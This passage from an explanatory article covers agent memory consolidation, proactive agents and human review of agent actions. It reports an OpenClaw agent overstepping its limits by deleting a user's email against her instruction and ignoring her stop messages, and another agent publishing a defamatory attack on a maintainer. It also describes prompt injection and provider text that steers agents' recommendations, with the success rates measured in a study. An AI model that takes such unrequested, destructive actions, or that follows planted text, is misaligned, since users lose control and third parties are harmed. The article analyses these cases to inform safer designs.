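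Pro-Memory does lead RWM, but by less than the table suggests. In the tests with both Claude models, Pro-Memory received the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, and the other methods didn't. In repeated runs on three models without this feedback, it led the strongest alternative on PM-Bench by an average of 1.9 F1 points. On another model, GLM-4.7, RWM did slightly better, even though it also received no feedback.

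Keeping a list of pending intentions also contributed less than I expected. When Bei and colleagues wiped the list at every new event, F1 fell by only about 2 points. The acting model could probably still see the original request, since 80 short steps take up little of a modern context window. A list should matter more for a two-month-old request, but PM-Bench doesn't test any that old. Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones did more harm, lowering Haiku's F1 by 8.5 points and more than doubling its false alarms.

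On ProactiveBench, Pro-Memory raised Sonnet 4.5's F1 from 17% without memory to 74%, which looks like a huge improvement. The counts behind the scores are less impressive:

| | Offers made at 233 events | Offers the judge accepted | Correct decisions, including silences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 24 | 8 | 156 |
| Pro-Memory | 171 | 104 | 159 |

The agent identified far more chances to help, but it also made 67 unwanted offers, and its share of correct decisions barely improved. F1 still rose because it excludes correct decisions to stay silent. With GPT-4o, Pro-Memory made 26 more correct decisions than the same model without memory, but plain similarity search did equally well.

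### Dreaming

Notes get messier the longer an agent uses them. After a few months, the bakery file may contain the same preference five times and two different dates for one meeting. Rewriting stored records into shorter summaries or general lessons is called consolidation. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered a version they call dreaming, in which a model rereads past conversations in the background and rewrites the memory.

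*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the harness waits until the agent is idle to extract facts and resolve contradictions. Both tasks take expensive model calls, and every step during a run delays the agent, so the harness only adds raw records to a log during the run.

Anthropic released dreaming for its hosted agents as a research preview in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the job takes a memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 sessions, and typically runs for minutes to tens of minutes. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, adds patterns it found across sessions, and writes the result to a new store. It never changes the original store, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

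The main evidence that dreaming helps comes from Harvey, a legal AI company. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the agents must have started at about 17% or lower. They had learned things such as workarounds for particular file types, and one workaround might fix many tasks that had failed for the same reason. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say how the agents would have done if their old notes had been left alone. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes another customer, whose document checks became 30% faster, but that gain came from memory across sessions, not dreaming.

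OpenAI uses dreaming in ChatGPT. When the company introduced memory in 2024, ChatGPT saved facts mainly when users told it to. A background process began to supplement those saved facts in 2025, and a new version became the main system in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the new version writes a prose profile divided into categories such as work and travel. Users can view a summary and correct it.

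OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that the company cut the computing needed to serve the feature to free users by a factor of about five and improved recall of facts about the user. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, puts the scores at 41.5% for the 2024 system, about 68% for 2025 and 82.8% for 2026. These figures are approximate because other outlets read them off OpenAI's charts. They compare dreaming with OpenAI's earlier memory systems, not with a system that keeps every conversation and searches it.

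Rewriting a memory can fix one error and introduce another. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT stores that a user is going to Singapore in July, then updates the memory once the trip ends to say that the user went there in July 2026. This stops ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in the wrong country. But if the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the same update would record a visit that never happened.

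*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tests a theory that dreams distort the day's events to stop the brain from learning them too narrowly. To get more general lessons, the experiment corrupted the text that a model rewrote into memory each night, but this didn't help.

### What repeated rewriting does

A fair test of consolidation needs an agent that simply keeps its raw records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, made this comparison on a stream of ARC-AGI problems, which are puzzles where the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 updated its memory one problem at a time, and the researchers limited what each update could do. These are the scores after 400 updates:

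| What the model could do to its memory | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The 50.0% result is easy to misread. That memory was "append-only", but it still consisted of lessons written by the model, not raw records.

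Judging by the table, letting the model see its old lessons did about as much harm as letting it rewrite them, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion raised the score by 20.8 points. Hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised it by 20 points, presumably because a mistaken lesson no longer influenced the next. Even the best of these variants scored lower than using the raw records, so the model lost something useful the first time it turned a solution into a lesson.

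In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its memory after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 53% of those puzzles. When it instead wrote the memory in one pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle.

The drop from 100% may exaggerate the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. A wider set of 33 puzzles gives a better estimate. Averaged over ten runs, the model solved 58.5% of them without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds.

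They traced the damage to three kinds of mistake:

- **Combining experiences that don't belong together.** Models merged lessons from different types of puzzle, although they could tell the types apart when they had time to sort them.
- **Dropping the conditions.** A lesson about moving an object in a household game lost its limits, then misled the agent on a task where it had to clean the object first.
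- **Learning the examples too closely.** After many similar puzzles, the memory worked for exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Suppose the consultant asks for a one-page briefing because Thursday's meeting is short. The agent might drop that condition when it updates its memory and record that the consultant always wants one page.

Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memory, though not all ended up worse than they were without it. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without memory, peaked at 80% with it and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then dropped to 48%. The paper didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better lessons.

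Lessons did beat raw records for some models on AppWorld, which tests agents in a set of simulated apps. The harness in these experiments could also fit all the stored records into the context window, which an assistant with years of history can't do. Zhang and colleagues accept that some summarizing is eventually unavoidable, but they advise keeping the raw records as evidence and letting the agent decide when a lesson is worth writing.

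### Errors that outlive their source

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle that they call error reproduction. Suppose the agent has stored the false rule that the bakery never reads attachments:

1. The agent follows the rule and pastes the whole contract into an email.
2. The harness logs the run, and the client happens to reply.
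3. The consultant spots the false rule and deletes it.
4. The agent later looks for patterns in its logs, sees a long email followed by a reply, and writes the rule again.

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of what the agent did and how it turned out, but stores no lessons. For each new task, the harness retrieves similar records and either gives them to the model unchanged or has the model turn them into temporary guidance, which the harness discards afterwards. This prevents bad rules from accumulating in storage, though a bad log entry can still mislead the agent.

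They tested this on a household game, a shopping site and simulated science experiments, with three models. The average success rates were:

| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Raw records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |

The agents with both raw records and lessons had the most memory, yet did worse than those with raw records alone. In a more direct comparison, the agent wrote guidance the same way but either stored or discarded it. It scored 3 to 28 points higher in all four settings when it discarded the guidance.

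These results make a good case against storing lessons by default, but they don't establish that errors reproduce in the way Wang and colleagues suggest. In most settings, lessons descended from suspect lessons were more often suspect. But the researchers counted a lesson as suspect if agents did worse when they retrieved it, which could also happen if they retrieved it for harder tasks.

A good lesson can still be very useful. In a small test of 30 AppWorld tasks, correct rules written in advance raised success from 23% to 40%. Incorrect rules lowered it from 23% to 20%, a difference of one task.

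### Duplicates and details

Puzzles and games mostly test learned procedures. Remembering what a person said is a different job, and Kerestecioglu and colleagues tested it with LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past chats. With about 50 conversations to search for each question, they compared keeping everything with two ways of shrinking the store:

| Memory | All questions | What the assistant had said | The user's preferences |
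| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw conversations | 78.4% | 94.6% | 56.7% |
| Duplicates removed | 76.8% | 96.4% | 70.0% |
| Similar passages merged aggressively | 48.4% | 39.3% | 56.7% |

Removing duplicates made no clear difference overall. Aggressive merging made results much worse, because it replaced specific statements with summaries of whole groups of them. If the consultant asks which hotel the agent recommended in May, a summary like "discussed travel options" doesn't contain the answer. The fall to 48.4% came from one fairly crude method, so it isn't an estimate of how much would be lost if a careful model did the merging.

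The gain on preferences looks promising but amounts to four more correct answers out of 30, which could easily be chance.

Removing duplicates was more useful for 120,000 events from the issue tracker of a popular code editor, where the same kinds of update recur constantly. Together with a rule for forgetting old events, it shrank the store by 58%. Later activity referred to 97% of the remaining events, compared with 75% when the system kept everything. An office agent's log of calendar notices probably resembles the issue tracker, while its record of client conversations is closer to LongMemEval.

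### Checking before saving

Some newer systems try to make consolidation safer instead of giving it up. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, check each update for three kinds of error:

- **Omission**, where the update leaves out something important. One existing system dropped the dates of a split and a reunification.
- **Corruption**, where it damages correct information. Another moved Voltaire from the 18th century to the 17th.
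- **Hallucination**, where it adds something that neither the new text nor the old memory supports.

TrustMem uses these checks to train the model that writes the memory. This model proposes several updates to the same memory, a separate model scores them, and the first model is trained to prefer the best update to the worst. Compared with the best existing system for each type of error, TrustMem cut omissions by 40.1%, corruption by 79.1% and hallucination by 50.0%.

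Training rewarded whatever the checking model approved of, so scores on ordinary questions are more convincing evidence. TrustMem averaged 66.3 across one set of seven tests, compared with 58.8 for a model that read the original text and 56.7 for one that retrieved the two closest passages. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out that a model can learn to consolidate memory well.

Other designs rewrite memories less often or keep a way to get back to the original. Dai and colleagues' RecMem leaves a conversation raw until its topic recurs. For casual chats, they suggest summarizing only when a new exchange has at least five earlier ones with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. Regular discussion of the bakery's prices would trigger a summary, but a single question about parking nearby would not. RecMem cut the cost of building the memory by up to 87% and gave more accurate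 answers than three existing systems. It does rewrite its summaries as new exchanges arrive, but the raw exchanges stay searchable. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a form of dreaming that looks only at records related to recent ones, plans cautious edits, and tracks which records each new entry came from.

Screening lessons doesn't always make them worth storing. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new lessons for a shopping agent, its success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But their design without stored lessons reached 56.0% in the same test, and adding the screened lessons lowered that to 44.0%.

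### When a summary is worth what it loses

The simplest reason to summarize is to use fewer tokens. Suppose the consultant's agent runs 40 times a day and each run leaves a record of 2,000 tokens. Putting ten raw records into the context of every run would take 800,000 tokens a day. Using a 1,000-token profile instead would take 40,000, plus about 80,000 for a model to reread the day's records each night. The total is roughly 15% of what the raw records would take. The saving is smaller if most runs need only one or two records, and it disappears if a bad summary makes the agent repeat its work.

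Even a long history may not justify building a memory system, because searching the raw text can work as well. Kerestecioglu and colleagues repeated their test with 475 conversations per question, too many to fit in the model's context window. Searching the raw text still gave 71.2% correct answers. Their own system matched this only when its memory could grow to 200,000 tokens, and it fell to 49.2% with a 50,000-token limit.

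Summaries have a clearer advantage when the answer depends on the whole history. In Yang and colleagues' tests, TrustMem had its largest relative lead in summarizing a book, where it scored 22.6 against 4.2 for retrieving two passages. For the consultant, a question such as "is the bakery losing interest?" also depends on the whole history, because the evidence might be a slow change in tone over 200 emails that no ten of them would show.

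Stable preferences also suit summaries. The consultant's preference for short briefings rarely changes, applies to most runs and doesn't depend on exact wording. Prices, dates and promises are less suitable, because a small change makes them wrong and an agent may act on them months later. The agent can keep those in the original and put a pointer in the summary. A line such as "fixed price ends 31 March (signed contract, clause 4)" is barely longer than one without its source, and it lets the agent open the contract in the January run before saying anything about giving notice.

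## What goes wrong when an agent acts without a request?

Suppose the consultant types "tell the finance director that Thursday still works". The request limits the agent to one email, to one person, on one subject. It also shows that someone is at the keyboard and will probably see the result within minutes and can object. Anyone can then judge the email by comparing it with the request.

Now suppose the agent starts up on 20 January to check on the bakery, and its only instruction is "look after my clients". It has to decide whether to write to anyone and what to offer, perhaps while the consultant is asleep. It might promise the bakery a discount for staying that the consultant had neither ruled out nor agreed to.

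A request such as "Sort out my inbox" offers little protection because it shows that the user is present but hardly limits what the agent may do. Even a careful request can lose its effect partway through a run.

### The instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". According to Yue's account, reproduced by Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to shorten the history, a step called compaction. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

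Yue's screenshots show four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., starting with a question about what the agent was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), she lost hundreds of emails.

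This agent was reactive, since Yue had started the run herself. The deletions were still unrequested, because she had asked only for suggestions.

Her setup made the mistake possible because the agent had the power to delete, and only a sentence in the conversation restrained it. If the harness had blocked deletions until she approved them, losing that sentence would have led to a few unwanted approval requests. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it couldn't reveal the problem.

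The lost instruction may be only part of the explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

It is also unclear why her messages had no effect. Some harnesses hold new messages until the current run ends, so the model may not have received them in time. A dependable stop button has to halt the harness itself, which Yue eventually did by killing every process on the computer. Afterwards the agent admitted breaking her rule and promised not to do it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise is only model output and doesn't prevent the next compaction from dropping another instruction.

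### The attack that nobody reviewed

Earlier that month, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the submission. According to Willison, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh investigated in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and calls the 1,100-word attack defamatory and partly invented.

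The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog quotes the statement. The owner had set up the agent, also on OpenClaw, to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to create its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and responding to them. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

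The agent also blogged about its work so that the owner could read the blog instead of receiving messages, so its progress reports were public before the owner had read them. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the owner's data but not the people the agent wrote about.

A file describing the agent's personality contained lines such as "Don't stand down", along with an invitation to the agent to edit the file. The owner doesn't know when that line appeared. Shambaugh considers three explanations:

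- **The agent wrote and published the attack on its own (75%).** Either the owner had written a combative personality file, or the agent had made it more combative through its own edits.
- **The owner directed or approved the attack (20%).** The owner is anonymous, and nobody can verify the statement or the file.
- **A person wrote it while pretending to be an AI (5%).**

These odds are one person's judgment, though activity data supports the first explanation. The agent published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night. Activity that long is good evidence that software was running the account, but the owner could still have sent the agent a message during those hours.

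Even if the owner's account is accurate, the model wasn't the only cause of the attack. The owner had told the agent to respond without asking and had set it up to publish without review. After the attack, the owner told it to "act more professional", then left it running for six more days.

### Old intentions, repeated actions and unnoticed bills

A request made a minute ago almost certainly reflects what the user wants. A standing instruction can go out of date without the agent finding out. If 2% of an agent's standing instructions go out of date each week, the share that is wrong after $w$ weeks without a review is

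$$1-0.98^{w}$$

or about 18% after 10 weeks and 41% after 26. Suppose the consultant tells the agent in November to offer the bakery a lower price if it seems likely to leave, then agrees a new price by phone in December. In January the agent could follow its instruction exactly and undercut the new deal. Adding an expiry date to each instruction would help, as would checking with the consultant before acting on an old one.

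Repeated actions do more damage when nobody is watching. An agent that makes the same mistake $r$ times an hour will make it about $rt$ times if nobody checks for $t$ hours. If an agent with a half-hourly heartbeat sends the bakery the same reminder at every heartbeat, it will send 30 between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. A person at the keyboard would probably stop it after one or two. Unique keys can block exact repeats, but the system may treat a reworded reminder as a new action.

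The same arithmetic applies to costs. At 50 cents a run, a half-hourly heartbeat costs about $63 from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. If a fault makes every run schedule another one a minute later, the weekend costs $1,890.

A spending cap of $30 a day would keep that weekend's bill below $120, but the faulty runs would use up each day's budget within an hour, and the agent would then miss any real work. The cap therefore needs to be paired with a separately funded alarm, like the one Orbyt Labs used.

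### Why background reading invites other people's instructions

Prompt injection is text that someone writes to make an agent that reads it follow their instructions instead of the user's. It can work because emails, web pages and the user's request all reach the model as text in the same context window. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page is entitled to decide what the page contains, but not what a reader's agent does.

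An agent that reads in the background sees far more of this text. When the consultant asks for a briefing, the agent might open six emails from two known people. If it watches the whole mailbox, it might read 200 messages a day, and anyone who knows the address can add one. If one message in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, an agent that reads six messages a day has about a 20% chance of reading one within a year, while an agent that reads 200 is almost certain to. Either agent might ignore the planted instructions it reads, but the second has many more chances to follow one.

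A broad standing goal also makes a planted instruction harder to recognise. If the consultant asked for a summary, forwarding the contract clearly has nothing to do with the request, but it might be part of the job if the goal is "look after my clients".

Memory lets a planted instruction affect an agent long after the agent first read it. The agent might read a message in November and save part of it as a note, which the harness loads into the January run. Deleting the message in December wouldn't remove the note. If consolidation drops the note's source, a stranger's instruction could look like the consultant's own preference. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that attackers don't always need direct access to the memory, because an agent can store harmful records during ordinary interactions.

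### Providers that steer the agent's advice

A planted instruction doesn't have to make the agent do anything forbidden. Wang and colleagues studied companies that use the text about their own products to influence what a proactive agent recommends. They describe the agent's ordinary behaviour as

$$\pi(G, X, Z) = (c, r, s)$$

$G$ is the user's task, $X$ is the public information about the options, and $Z$ is the relevant private information about the user. The agent produces a recommendation $c$, a reason $r$ why it suits this user, and an offer $s$ of further help. The provider tries to make the agent recommend the provider's product, connect it to the user's needs, and offer help with adopting it. The provider can add text only to its own product's record. It can't see $Z$, change the listed facts or give the agent new permissions.

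Suppose the consultant needs invoicing software, and the agent knows that the consultant lost track of two invoices last year. A supplier doesn't know this, but if its text steers the agent, the agent will use the lost invoices to make a personal case for the supplier's product.

The researchers built 144 test cases from tasks such as shopping, travel and choosing research software. Each had three options, and the provider's product always met the user's core requirements, though it was sometimes the weakest of the three. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models took turns playing the user. The researchers ran every case with neutral text and with the steering text in three settings:

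- **PARE**, where the agent can look up the user's notes;
- **TGL**, Liu and colleagues' design, where a small network decides when to wake the language model;
- **ProPerSim**, where the software automatically retrieves what it knows about the user.

The table gives averages over the six simulated users, with the neutral result first:

| Setting | Agent recommended the provider's product | Agent correctly linked it to the user's private information | User chose it |
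| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PARE | 42.9% → 99.8% | 0.2% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% → 95.6% | 0% → 68.2% | 15.9% → 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% → 73.5% | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% |

Promotion worked best when the agent tailored it to the user. With GPT-5 as both assistant and user in PARE, text that only promoted the product led the user to choose it in 43.8% of cases. Adding directions to use the user's private information raised this to 79.9%, while adding only an offer of further help lowered it to 34.0%. In a separate test, the researchers showed saved proposals to simulated users without running the agent again. Users accepted 24 of 43 ordinary promotional proposals and 39 of 43 that correctly matched the product to their needs. They accepted longer promotional proposals only slightly more often than ordinary ones and rejected every proposal with a mismatched configuration.

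The PARE result probably exaggerates the harm, because the steering text also made the agent do part of its job better. With neutral text, the agent almost never used the user's notes to support the provider's product. With GPT-5 as the user, only 36% of cases with neutral text ended with a choice of any product, compared with 90% with the steering text. ProPerSim is a fairer comparison because its agent personalised its advice in both conditions. The provider's product still gained 33.7 percentage points on average, so better personalisation can't easily explain the whole effect.

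Wang and colleagues also tested conversations of up to five exchanges about commitments such as attending an event or taking on unpaid work. With GPT-5 in both roles, the agent supported the provider's goal in 23 of 25 conversations, compared with 8 without the steering text. The user fully approved in 6 conversations with the steering text and 2 without it. The agent often promoted a commitment that the user then didn't make.

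All the users were simulated, so these rates can't predict how often real people would give in. The results do show that an approval gate may fail against this kind of influence, because the user's consent is genuine but based on advice that someone else has shaped.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Most of these failures have a matching limit that a developer can build into the harness, where neither compaction nor planted text can remove it:

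| Failure | Limit in the harness | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent loses an instruction to ask first | No delete or send tool without approval | Bad suggestions |
| An old intention no longer holds | Expiry dates on standing instructions | Changes before the expiry date |
| The agent repeats an action | Unique keys and a limit on actions per hour | Reworded repeats below the limit |
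| Costs run up unnoticed | A spending cap with a separate alarm | Missed work once the money runs out |
| Outside text gives instructions | Read-only tools during background reading | Biased advice |
| A planted instruction enters memory | A source attached to every note, and no permissions granted by notes | False facts |

The effect of defences against planted text is harder to calculate than the effect of a spending cap. Shared tests such as AgentDojo let researchers measure attacks and defences on the same tasks, but Wang and colleagues leave defences to future work, so their study can't show how much steering any defence would prevent. Restricting the agent to read-only tools would have made little difference in the study's main test, because the agent only had to give advice.

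One promising option is to compare the products a second time in a separate model call that receives only verified facts and the user's requirements. If the agent's recommendation changes without the providers' own text, the harness could warn the user. This would need a reliable way to extract the facts, and the second comparison would miss any useful information that appears only in the providers' descriptions.

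### What OpenAI's rules require

Developers can also train models to be careful about unrequested effects. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions run out. Several of the rules apply directly to agents that act unasked:

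- **Side effects.** The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.
- **Limits.** It should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly.
- **Opportunities.** If it finds something new that the user might want, it should check with the user.
- **Oversight.** It should support correction and shutdown, and report signs that something has gone wrong.

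Mowshowitz (2026) describes these changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and notes that the new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character.

The new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec covers outdated and misread intentions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically, but when a payee's bank details have changed, it checks with the user before paying. The user authorised routine payments, and a new account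 number may mean this payment isn't routine.

Trained habits have an advantage over instructions in a conversation, because compaction can't delete them. A model that reliably asked before any mass deletion would have protected Yue's inbox even after compaction deleted her message. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

The revision also moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, since users could already authorise such effects. Letting users decide makes sense because someone who wants an agent to clear out a folder shouldn't have to argue with it.

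Side effects can fall on people who have no say in the instructions. The owner of MJ Rathbun could have waived this principle, but Shambaugh bore the consequences. Other rules in the Spec, including root-level rules on private information and breaking the law, still protect third parties when a user lets an agent act without asking. But the user loses a chance to notice that an action would hurt someone else.

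## Where should people review an agent's work?

Besides approving actions before the agent takes them, a user can agree to the plan beforehand, answer the agent's questions, check its drafts or read the log afterwards. These methods catch different mistakes, but the attention a user gives to one leaves less for the others.

### From the plan to the log

| Point of review | What it can catch | What it costs | What it suits |
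| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing the goal or plan | A wrong aim, or a missing limit such as "don't write to the client" | A few minutes per job | Long or expensive jobs |
| Approving a single action | A wrong recipient, amount or file | An interruption and a delay each time | Actions that are hard to undo or affect other people |
| Answering a question | A gap in what the agent knows | An interruption, and a wait for the answer | Choices that depend on the user's preferences |
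| Checking a draft | Wrong facts, tone or promises | Time to read it and open its sources | Letters, reports and code that nobody has used yet |
| Inspecting the log | Repeated small errors, and work that doesn't match the report | Reading time, after any damage | Frequent actions that are easy to undo |

A misunderstanding is easiest to fix in the plan, before the agent has done any work. If the plan for the bakery includes offering a discount, the consultant can delete that line in seconds. But agreeing on a plan doesn't make the agent follow it. Agents in Oota and colleagues' tests often departed from their own written plans, so the harness also needs to enforce any important limit. A proactive agent that wakes at 2 a.m. has nobody to show a plan to. The nearest substitute is for the consultant to reread the agent's standing instructions every month or so.

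An approval gate is the last chance to stop an action. In a typical gate, documented by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, the harness saves the agent's state and the run pauses until the person answers. The gate works only if the person can see what will happen. Before approving an email, they need to see the recipients, the full text and any attachments, not the agent's summary of them.

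The pause may last all night, so the builder also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes a review in which a person can approve a draft, reject it or request changes, with limits on the waiting time and the number of rounds. If nobody answers a request to offer the bakery a discount, the request should expire and the agent should not make the offer.

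An agent's questions help only if it recognises that it lacks information. An agent that wrongly believes the consultant has agreed to a discount won't ask about it. The consultant could still catch the mistake by reading the draft, since the promised discount appears there, but the draft doesn't show what the agent left out.

Inspecting the log suits actions that someone can undo, provided somebody notices the mistake in time. Restoring an archived email takes a second, but it doesn't help if the deadline in the email has passed. Nobody can read every line of a busy agent's log, so the consultant might check a random sample. If 2% of the actions are wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 45% chance of including at least one wrong action, and a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance.

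### Notify, question and review

Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, set out LangChain's simpler division for agents that respond to events. The examples come from Chase's own email assistant:

- **Notify.** The agent flags something important that it has no power to act on, such as a document waiting for Chase's signature.
- **Question.** The agent asks for information it needs, such as whether Chase wants to go to a conference.
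- **Review.** The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email. Chase can approve it, edit it or tell the agent what to change.

An agent keeps working after it sends a notification, but with the other two types of message it stops until someone replies. These three types don't cover agreeing on a plan or reading the log, both of which matter more as runs get longer.

Where these messages appear also affects whether anyone deals with them. Chase's team first sent them through Slack, where unanswered ones soon piled up and were easy to lose. They then built an "Agent Inbox", a separate page that lists every open request. In an earlier post, Chase had imagined something like a customer support dashboard showing each request's priority, but the first version of the inbox sorted requests only by time, so a question about the bakery's notice date could sit below a dozen about newsletters.

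### Sixty requests a day

Suppose the consultant's agent asks for approval 60 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read. Reading them takes half an hour a day, or two and a half hours in a five-day week. Suppose also that two of the 60 daily requests are bad, or ten a week. The table shows what the consultant gets from the same two and a half hours as attention declines.

| Share of bad actions caught | Caught per week | Let through per week | Review time per bad action caught |
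| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 25 minutes |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | 50 minutes |
| 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 hours |

The last column also indicates which actions are worth reviewing. If a request takes time $t$ to read, a share $p$ of requests are bad and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those, then each bad action caught costs

$$\frac{t}{p\,c}$$

An attentive consultant should have to approve an action before it runs if a mistake would take more than about 17 minutes to fix. If the consultant catches only 5% of bad actions, requiring approval is worthwhile only when the average mistake would take more than five hours to fix.

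Now suppose software sorts the requests and sends the consultant only ten a day, including 90% of the bad ones. With a full minute for each, the consultant catches 90% of the bad requests they receive, or $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of all bad requests, in 50 minutes a week. Reading all 60 would catch more only if the consultant stayed attentive enough all day to catch over 81% of the bad ones. The weakness of sorting is that nobody sees the bad request that the software lets through each week.

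### What people do when an agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest published study of how people supervise a coding agent. Among new users of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, as Blockchain News reports. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

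These two changes are compatible because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by saying no, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when needed. But manual approval is the default, and in the text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic accepts that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users configuring the product to their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start. And an interruption doesn't prove that the agent was doing something wrong.

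Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the study. This is encouraging for an agent working unattended, since nobody is there to interrupt it, but the figure doesn't show how often Claude Code should have asked and didn't.

People approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would reject both bad requests and still approve 97% of the 60.

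Other figures in the August post are harder to explain away. By then, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some rejections must have been matters of taste, but users were evidently reading the plans.

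There is much less evidence about agents for everyday work. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, tested one of OpenAI's dots for a few days before launch and had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages". He found it too buggy to recommend, but still came to use it more than any other part of ChatGPT. The review doesn't separate deliberate approval requests from faults, so it can't show whether dots request approval too often. Dropped messages are a problem for any approval system, because a lost request leaves the agent waiting while the owner assumes work is under way.

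### A test with dangerous commands

To find out whether people read what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

| | Dangerous commands blocked |
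| --- | --- |
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic reviewer, on the same commands | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic treats the drop as a sign of fatigue. It could also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click without reading get there sooner. Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point.

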